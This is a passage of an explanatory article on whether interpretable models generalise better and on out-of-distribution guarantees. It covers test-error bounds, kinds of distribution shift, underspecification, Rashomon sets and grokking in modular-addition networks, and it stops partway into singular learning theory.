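# Interpretability, generalisation and the need for out-of-distribution guarantees in broadly trained models

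## What generalisation, distribution and interpretability mean

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting them to examples. A photo classifier, for instance, may be a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula labels most photos in a collection correctly. Generalisation is how well the trained model performs on inputs outside that collection. Interpretability, which seems at first to be a separate matter, is whether people can follow how the model gets from an input to an answer.

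Does understanding how a network works have anything to do with how well it performs on new data? Do formal guarantees about unfamiliar inputs still matter once a model has trained on most existing data? The answers depend heavily on what "new data" and "understanding" mean, so the definitions come first.

### Expected error and training error

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) sets out the standard framework. An unknown probability distribution p(X, Y) generates pairs of an input X and its right answer Y. The learner receives n such pairs, the training set, and returns a rule h that gives an answer for any input. A loss function ℓ scores each answer, usually 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, but some mistakes can be worse than others. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth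 3,000,000.

The training error is the average loss on the training set:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

The expected error is the average loss over everything the distribution could produce, weighted by how likely it is:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

People can compute the training error. What they care about is the expected error, which they never observe directly.

A low training error proves little by itself. Suppose a learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are 2n students, and the learner sees a random sample of n and can choose any rule. It can reach a training error of zero by memorising the sample. But it can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half, so Seldin puts its expected error at a quarter or more. This is why developers hold back a test set of examples that they don't use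 in training.

Nearly all the theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each example comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. It also assumes that the inputs the model receives in use come from that distribution, which is called the training distribution. Inputs from it are in-distribution.

### What a test score guarantees

Take a model that its developers fixed before anyone looked at the test set. Each test example then works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability L(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far the share of wrong answers in n tosses can stray from that probability. If L̂(h) now stands for the error on the test set, then

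P( |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≥ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) ) ≤ δ

where δ is the chance of an unrepresentative test set that one is willing to accept. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136. So a model that gets 8% of the test set wrong has, with 95% confidence, a true error between about 6.6% and 9.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

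A guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a model's error or chance of failure stays below a stated bound. This formula gives about the simplest one there is. It doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it applies whether the model is a line of arithmetic or a network with a trillion parameters, even if nobody understands how the model works.

Relaxing the requirement that the model be fixed in advance widens the margin only moderately. If developers build 1,000 candidate models and use the test set to pick the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000 at once. This multiplies the 2/δ inside the logarithm by 1,000, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

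A failure of the assumption that use matches the test is much more serious, because the inequality then places no limit on the error in use. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Sometimes the model itself causes the mismatch. A program that predicts congestion on a computer network may learn from past traffic, but once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, new traffic no longer follows the same patterns.

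Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average performance. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a model whose average loss improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically on rare, safety-critical cases.

### Ways in which use can differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. Inputs from the new distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Calling an input OOD is not very informative without saying how the distributions differ, because different kinds of shift have different remedies.

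In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The contrast and brightness are different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts articles into local and world news and is then used for a newspaper in another city. The articles may be identical, but those that were local news in the first city are no longer local. A model that had learned the old labels perfectly would confidently misclassify them, and only information about the new city could help correct it.

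Other inputs do appear in training, but rarely. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discusses subpopulation shift, in which groups that were a minority in training can dominate in use. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and the model is wrong about every member of it. A test set of 10,000 holds about ten such cases, which add about 0.1 percentage points to the measured error. That is far inside the 1.4-point margin, so an ordinary test misses the danger. If the group later makes up half of the inputs, the error is at least 50%. This is formally a covariate shift too, since only the mix of inputs has changed.

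The hardest case is an input that could not have occurred in training. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that have some chance of turning up. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the exact definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution does not determine the relation between input and answer outside its support, because changing the answers there leaves the distribution unchanged. Even infinite training data would not settle those answers. Any claim about such inputs therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that similar inputs have similar answers, and the known bounds for shifted distributions all rest on some such assumption.

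It is hard to say what is truly out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model that trained on a large part of the internet. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, calls the boundary "ill-defined" for such systems. Part of the difficulty is that they train in stages, first on bulk text, then on instructions, then on human preferences. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines OOD relative to a particular stage, and adds that outsiders can often see only part of the bulk-text distribution, or none of it. Because OOD is so hard to define for these models, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a toy setting. It trains a model letter by letter on *TinyStories*, a collection of short stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote, presumably without spelling mistakes. It then adds typos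 to a chosen share of the words, which gives inputs the model has essentially never seen.

For large models, coverage is more useful in practice than the formal notion of support. Coverage is the degree to which the training data include the kinds of input the model receives in use. An input with a probability of one in 10³⁰ is in the support, but it almost certainly won't appear in any training set.

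### Two rules with the same score

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes a photo of a cow in a pasture, which a recognition system labelled "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. The system missed or poorly classified cows on a beach or by the waves.

In a simplified version, every training photo with a cow in it also shows grass, and no other photo does. A model could learn to answer "cow" when the picture contains a cow-shaped animal, or when it contains grass. Both rules make no mistakes in training or on a test set from the same source, however large, and the Hoeffding bound holds for each. But they give different answers for a cow on a beach and for an empty meadow. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

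This is underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured its practical effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's starting values, among other things. On ordinary test photos the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

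D'Amour and colleagues ran the same test on 30 models that all started from one network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. These models did far better, classifying 86.2% of ordinary photos and 55.5% of pixelated ones correctly, and the spread on pixelated photos shrank to 0.8 points. But on photos with reduced contrast, the spread was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller-data models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the smaller-data models got only 9% of the low-contrast photos right and so had little room to vary. Still, broader data improved accuracy but did not make the models all behave the same way.

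In the cow example, a good rule and a bad one score equally well. A spurious feature can also make the bad rule score better, and then more care in choosing among equally good rules would not help. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may have carried information about the doctor's judgement that the rest of the photo lacked. If so, the best-scoring rule for those data would have to use the ink, and it would fail in a clinic that runs the classifier before a doctor examines the patient.

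### Two senses of interpretability

D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their models by testing them on altered photos, which required them to think of alterations such as pixelation first. Looking inside the models is another possible way to learn which rule each one follows.

Interpretability has two meanings. It can be a property of a model, that people can follow how it works. One of Seldin's examples is highly interpretable in this sense. It predicts that a student will pass the exam if the average homework grade is above some threshold. Interpretability can also mean research into how a model works and the knowledge that results. A researcher may know quite precisely how a network with billions of parameters does one particular thing, even though the network lacks the property. A simple rule has the property but gives nobody any knowledge until someone reads it. People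 know little about how large networks work, either in part or as a whole. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce particular outputs, or why some models do so well on new data.

An epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues discuss shows how one of the two senses can hold without the other. It has two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values,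 and under 5% with the second.

Few models are easier to read than this one, but reading it was not enough to identify the right forecast. Working through the algebra does show that the early data cannot support a forecast of the peak, and that knowing the length of the illness would settle it.

Nobody can work through a large neural network in this way, so researchers study it piece by piece. They look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the internal computation that produces it, and for the circuit, the set of parts that carries the computation out. Three tools recur in this work:

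- **Ablation** removes or neutralises a part of the network to see what changes in its output.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as the presence of grass, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, and leaves open whether the network uses it.
- **A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** breaks the network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The hope is that a person can put a name to each feature.

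An explanation is faithful if it names what really causes the output, which researchers check by intervening on the supposed cause.

### The questions in detail

The question of whether understanding is related to performance on new data combines three questions, and the cow classifier can illustrate them all.

There is no obvious reason why models that are easier to follow must also generalise better. Checking for grass is, if anything, a simpler rule than recognising a cow, but it generalises less well.

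Can we predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs if we understand how it works? A researcher who has found that the classifier relies on grass can predict that it will have trouble with beach photos before trying any. An experiment with networks that judge whether parentheses balance tests this kind of prediction. The prediction can be accurate even when the model performs badly, so the answer to this question can be "yes" when the answer to the question about properties is "no".

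Understanding a network might help an engineer change its behaviour. If one part of the network detects grass and another detects the shape of the animal, the engineer might disable the grass detector and keep the rest. Experiments are needed to find out whether the parts of real networks can be separated this cleanly.

The question of guarantees arises because the Hoeffding bound, though it requires no understanding of the model, doesn't limit the model's error on inputs from a different distribution than the test set. Very broad training data might make that limitation harmless. If the training photos include cows on beaches, in snow and on boats, a cow on a beach is no longer unfamiliar, and a test set from the same broad source covers it. People still dispute how much falls outside such coverage, and whether failures there would be serious enough to justify demanding a proof in advance.

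## Whether models that are easier to understand generalise better

There is a natural argument that readable models should generalise better. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, point out that more complex models are harder for people to understand, and that learning theory links the complexity of a family of models to performance on unseen data. Simple models would then usually be both easier to understand and less prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training set that don't recur in new data.

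### Why simple rules overfit less

The claim about overfitting has a proof behind it. The Hoeffding margin for picking the best of several models on a test set also covers a learner that picks a rule by its training error. If the learner chooses from a family of |F| rules that somebody fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the family satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

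where L̂(h) is now the training error. Take 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. Twenty bits are enough to number about a million rules, and for a family of that size the margin is 3.0 percentage points. A network with about 3,000 parameters takes 100,000 bits to write down. For a family that large the formula gives a margin of 186 percentage points, which is no limit at all.

Much bigger networks generalise well in practice, so the lack of a useful bound doesn't mean a network will generalise badly. Nagarajan and Li suggest that training may pick functions from a much simpler subset of those the network could represent.

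The step from simplicity to readability is weaker. The bound depends on how many rules the learner could have chosen, regardless of how readable they are. Suppose someone generates 1,000 huge networks at random and a learner then picks the one with the lowest training error. The margin is only 2.3 points, although nobody could follow any of the networks. Conversely, the rule "answer yes if sin(ωx) is positive" fits on one line and has one adjustable number, ω. But if the inputs are 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, every pattern of answers has a value of ω that reproduces it, so a learner that can choose ω to any precision can memorise its training set.

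### Many models that do equally well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many problems a simple model as good as the best complex one exists, and that developers just haven't looked for it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a family F whose training error is within a small amount θ of the best one, f̂:

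{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of a family of models that belongs to this set. When many models are good, at least one of them is more likely to be simple.

One of their theorems concerns a large family of models that contains a smaller, simpler one. Suppose some simple model has a true error within γ of the best in the large family. Then, with high probability, the best simple model's training error exceeds the best true error in the large family by at most γ plus a small sampling margin. In that case, a developer can search only the simple family and lose little accuracy.

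Semenova and colleagues illustrate how often this might happen by imagining that the simple models are a random sample from a family of 100,000. If 1% of the family is good, 526 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% is good, it takes 5,156. Real simple models are not a random sample, and they call the example artificial. They also concede that nobody can check the theorem's main assumption, because it is about true errors. The best available hint that it holds is that many standard algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data.

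In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why the ratio is often large in areas like criminal justice, lending and healthcare. Outcomes in these areas depend partly on chance. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job.

Noisy labels make it harder to tell a complex model from a slightly less accurate simple one. Suppose the complex model is wrong 5% of the time and the simple one 7%. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, the measured error rates become 23% and 24.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, while the random variation in each measured error grows by 70–90%, so it takes far more data to tell the two models apart. Noise also makes complex models do visibly worse on held-out data than in training, so a sensible analyst switches to a simpler family.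 On 19 datasets, Semenova, Chen and colleagues found that simpler families had a larger share of models close to the best.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument particularly for noisy tabular data. Whether a photo shows a cow depends much less on chance, so noise gives less reason to expect a simple rule for recognising cows. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports vision networks that classify images by comparing them with known cases and match the accuracy of unconstrained networks.

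However, the readable models only match the accuracy of the less readable ones, and only on data from the training distribution. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, connects the Rashomon effect with underspecification, and *Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that equally accurate models may disagree about which features matter. A Rashomon set large enough to contain a readable rule that recognises cows by the animal itself may also contain a readable rule that relies on the grass around it.

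Rudin's experience suggests that readability could also help by letting experts correct a model. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, about a project to predict weak points in New York's power grid from messy records, some dating from the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, the engineers found faults in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. This is one anecdote without figures, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on simple rules overfitting less. The engineers knew things that weren't in the data, and they could only apply that knowledge to a model they could read.

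### A theorem about local explanations

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) connects interpretability and generalisation in a single inequality. It starts from a common way of explaining an opaque model f, which is to fit, for each input, a simple function that imitates f near that input. This function is usually linear, so people can read its coefficients even if they can't read f.

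Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem for a training set of m examples is

test error ≤ training error + misfit + ρ · R

with errors measured as average squared differences. To calculate the misfit, draw an input x and a nearby point x′, take the explanation made at x′, and see how far its prediction for x is from f(x). R is the complexity of the simple functions, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It equals 1 if they all coincide and √m if they are completely separate.

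With 10,000 examples, R is some constant divided by 100, and ρ lies between 1 and 100. The last term is a hundredth of that constant if the neighbourhoods coincide and the whole constant if they are separate, in which case more data would not reduce it. A function that is close to linear over wide regions keeps both terms small. For a jagged function, wide neighbourhoods make the misfit large and narrow ones make ρ large. On standard regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which the misfit did not rise sharply and ρ grew only as about m^0.2, which is roughly 6 for 10,000 examples.

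They conclude that an easier-to-interpret function "enjoys better generalization guarantees". This claim is only about guarantees, so a jagged function with a useless bound may still perform well. For images, the neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bound becomes trivial. The theorem also assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. The experiments measured the terms of the bound and how well explanations fit new data, but not whether more explainable models had lower test error.

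"Interpretable" also has an unusual meaning here. The rule "answer 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones" is easy to read, but its answer flips at every step, so no straight line fits it over any stretch of numbers. The theorem connects generalisation to smoothness, which also happens to make functions easy to explain locally.

### A formula that extrapolated better than its network

Results on unfamiliar inputs are rarer. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted a formula from a neural network and compared the two on inputs unlike those in training. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The network and the formula both predicted how much denser than average the matter is at each halo from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby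 halos.

Their network calculates a "message" from each neighbour, adds the messages up, and turns the total into a prediction. During training, a penalty on large messages pushed the network to use as few numbers per message as possible, and it ended up using one. A search program then looked for short formulas that imitate the message function and the final step. Cranmer and colleagues put these together and refitted the constants to the data. The result for halo i is

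δ̂ᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the halo's mass and eᵢ is a sum over its neighbours, in which heavy and close neighbours count most.

To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20% of halos (those with δ above 1) and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
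| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but its error more than doubled on the dense ones, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. Anyone choosing by an ordinary test score would probably have picked the network. A likely reason the formula did better on dense halos is that networks of this type consist of linear pieces, which continue in a straight line beyond the data, while a formula continues along its own curve and does well if that curve is right.

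This is evidence that a readable model can generalise better out-of-distribution, though it comes from one dataset and one kind of shift. Physics is also the field where short formulas have worked best. In tests on systems with known force laws, the method did not always recover the law. The most readable formula was also not the most accurate, as a simpler hand-made formula had an error of 0.121 on the full data, compared with 0.0882 for the extracted one.

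In a second case, *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* compared 166 opaque networks with 120 interpretable models at judging how difficult a text is. Its five baselines included ChatGPT. The interpretable models did best on out-of-distribution texts. But they used features based on research into what people find hard to process, so their advantage may come from that knowledge as much as from their transparency.

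### Good predictions from a wrong account

A model that is easy to understand and predicts well may still describe the wrong process. Ptolemy's model, which put the Earth at the centre of the solar system, predicted the movements of the planets as accurately as Copernicus's model did.

Neuroscientists have demonstrated the problem with simulated nerve cells, for which they know the right answer. In the simulation, a cell's activity drifts over a landscape and tends to settle in the valleys. The fitted model is a curve that shows the shape of this landscape, so anyone can read it. During training, the curve first approaches the true shape and then develops false features that fit noise in the data. These features hardly affect how well it predicts new signals. The researchers repeated the simulation many times and always kept the curve that scored best on held-out data. Some of these curves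 were close to the truth and others had false features, because held-out data contain noise too.

A different selection rule worked better. They fitted curves to two separate samples, compared curves of equal complexity, and stopped when the two began to disagree. True features recur across samples, so disagreement reveals errors due to noise. It would not reveal the grass rule, because grass appears with cows in every sample from the same source.

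### Networks whose units respond to one class

The evidence so far concerns models that are readable as a whole. Early researchers of large networks often looked instead for single units with an obvious meaning, such as one that responds mainly to photos of dogs. If readability helped generalisation, one might expect better networks to have more such units.

The usual measure is the class selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

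In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained 200 identically designed networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and measured their accuracy as more and more units were ablated. The five networks that generalised best lost less accuracy than the five that generalised worst. Among 192 networks with various training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network that memorises its examples uses more of its capacity than one that finds a general pattern, so ablating random units is more likely to remove some that it relies on.

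Selective units were not especially important. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.095 in a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits.

Ablation shows only what happens when a unit is removed from a trained network, and other units may perform the same function. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore rewarded or penalised selectivity during training. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, but strong enough penalties reduced accuracy. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

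*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) complicated this picture by following a larger network, ResNet-50, through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell. Suppressing it from the start made the final network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass on made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units begin as crude shortcuts that the network later stops needing. They also cite a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos on altered photos, in which less selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

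A review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), concludes that selectivity is not necessary for better performance. That is fair for image classifiers, but a class like "dog" is only one kind of thing a unit might represent. Leavitt and Morcos themselves mention a 2018 study by Ukita, in which units that prefer edges at a particular angle were associated with better generalisation. Many researchers now look for features spread over many units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find. The selectivity experiments are evidence against interpreting networks one unit at a time, but they leave open whether networks with clearer distributed features generalise better.

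### Simple patterns inside an opaque network

A network that people can't understand as a whole may still rely partly on simple patterns. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide an input into pieces, such as ten patches of a photo, and record the network's output for every combination of visible and hidden patches (2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for ten patches). They then express each output as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect only if all of its patches are visible, and an OR interaction adds its effect if at least one is. The order of an interaction is the number of patches in it.

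The sum matches all 1,024 outputs exactly, but a sum of this form can do so for any function of ten on/off inputs. The substantive finding is that a small number of interactions accounts for nearly all of the output.

Cheng and colleagues trained several image and text networks until they overfitted. Before overfitting began, the networks relied mostly on low-order interactions, with fewer and fewer at higher orders. The interactions that emerged during overfitting were mostly medium-order.

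He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, test each interaction separately. They train a second network on the test set and check whether the same interaction strongly affects its output in the same direction. For example, red feathers together with a long beak might favour "flamingo" in both bird classifiers. Early in training, networks lost many interactions that failed this check and gained a few simple ones that passed. Later, they learned more complex interactions, which passed less often. Researchers investigate how such changes come about by studying grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and by using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of model complexity.

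These results support the simplicity argument for individual interactions within a model, but only in-distribution, because an interaction counts as generalising if it recurs in the test set. A single patch of grass that favours "cow" is an interaction of order one, the simplest kind, and would easily meet that criterion.

### A common cause

Readability does not entail good generalisation, since the grass rule is completely transparent and still fails on a beach.

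A model can generalise well without being easy to understand. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, training image classifiers on broader data made them much better at classifying pixelated photos but no easier to understand.

Readability and good generalisation are linked only in some fields, where they have a common cause. If a few familiar quantities govern the data in a regular way, as in the dark matter simulation, a model that captures this regularity can be short enough to read and will also tend to generalise. Very noisy data can't support a complex model, so a readable one loses little. Where neither condition holds, as with most photos and most language, there is little reason to expect readable models to do better.

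A common cause also fits the result of Leavitt and Morcos. If readability itself improved generalisation, training a network to have more readable units should have helped, but it made generalisation worse. Their experiment covers only one narrow kind of readability, so the evidence is suggestive at most. In Rudin's power grid project, readability does seem to have caused an improvement, but only because engineers read the models and corrected them.

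## How a general rule forms inside a network during training

Sometimes researchers can identify the part of a network that makes it generalise. In the most complete example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers, worked out from the weights how the networks did it, and traced when the method appeared during training (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*).

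### Sudden success on unseen pairs

The task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than a full turn. The researchers trained the network, a one-layer version of the transformers behind today's language models, on a random 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

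The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Anyone who stopped training at epoch 2,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. This delayed success is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### The algorithm on one small sum

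Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. For example, on a clock with five positions, 3 + 4 means starting at 3 and moving forward four positions, which gives 2.

Each step around this clock is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network represents a position by its cosine and sine, which are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

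cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and this position:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
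| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 positions on a circle, one step is only 3.2°, so a neighbouring answer scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles at once, on which one step turns by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first of these circles, but it scores −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

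To check that the network relies on this, Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in its internal activity that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell to half its original value. The explanation is therefore faithful and accounts for nearly everything the network does on this task.

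*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) successfully extends the same approach from addition to other mathematical groups. Networks with circular representations can use different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes one, nicknamed "Pizza", that some networks use instead of this "Clock".

### The rule grew before the test score did

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training, using two measures. The restricted loss measures how well the general rule would do alone, and they computed it by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output. The excluded loss measures how much the network still depends on memory. For this, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs.

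The network memorised its training pairs until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, because the network was coming to rely on the general rule even for pairs it had already memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule, and the test loss dropped sharply even though the rule had formed gradually.

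*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from "rote memorization to principled understanding". The ablations show that a compact rule replaced stored answers, whether or not "understanding" is the right word for it.

The two measures are less useful as an early warning, because computing them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

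### Why training gives up a perfect memory

A network that already gets every training pair right might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With it, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, but more confidence takes larger weights. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces the most confidence for a given size of weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

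A memorising circuit needs extra weight for nearly every new pair, but a general circuit does not. Suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight for every ten pairs, and the general rule takes 100 units however many pairs there are. With 500 pairs, memorising takes less weight, at 50 units. With 3,830 pairs it takes 383, so training can reduce the total by switching to the general rule. The two take equal weight at 1,000 pairs.

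If there is such a crossover, a network that has learned the general rule should lose it again when it continues training on too few examples. Nobody had reported this before Varma and colleagues predicted it. They trained a network on all the pairs, then continued on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". As they also predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the crossover, and at least six ended up partly general, with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. Successfully predicting new behaviour is much better evidence for an account than only fitting what people had already seen.

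The account is still incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has a similar bias.

Efficiency explains why networks end up using the general rule, but not why they memorise first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compare the speeds of the two processes. Using division modulo a prime, they timed how long networks of different sizes took to generalise, and how long they took to memorise a comparable set of random answers. Larger networks memorised much faster. Smaller ones often generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Networks can therefore learn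 a general rule without grokking. Grokking happens when a network can memorise faster than it can find the rule, which makes the two stages easy to tell apart.

### Singular learning theory

Varma and colleagues measure a solution's simplicity by the size of its weights. In singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, the measure is how much the weights can vary without making the network worse.

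A network with two weights, a and b, might have a loss that rises from its minimum as a² + b². The settings with a loss below some small ε then form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the output instead depends only on the sum of the weights, so that the loss is (a + b)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings with a loss below ε then form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the strip's area by only a factor of 10.

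In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. If the data pin down all d of a model's parameters, λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because many changes to their weights cancel out.

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one setting of the weights but spreads probability over all of them according to how well they fit the data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out Watanabe's main theorem. Leaving out smaller terms, a region of settings around a solution has the free energy

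F ≈ nL + λ ln n

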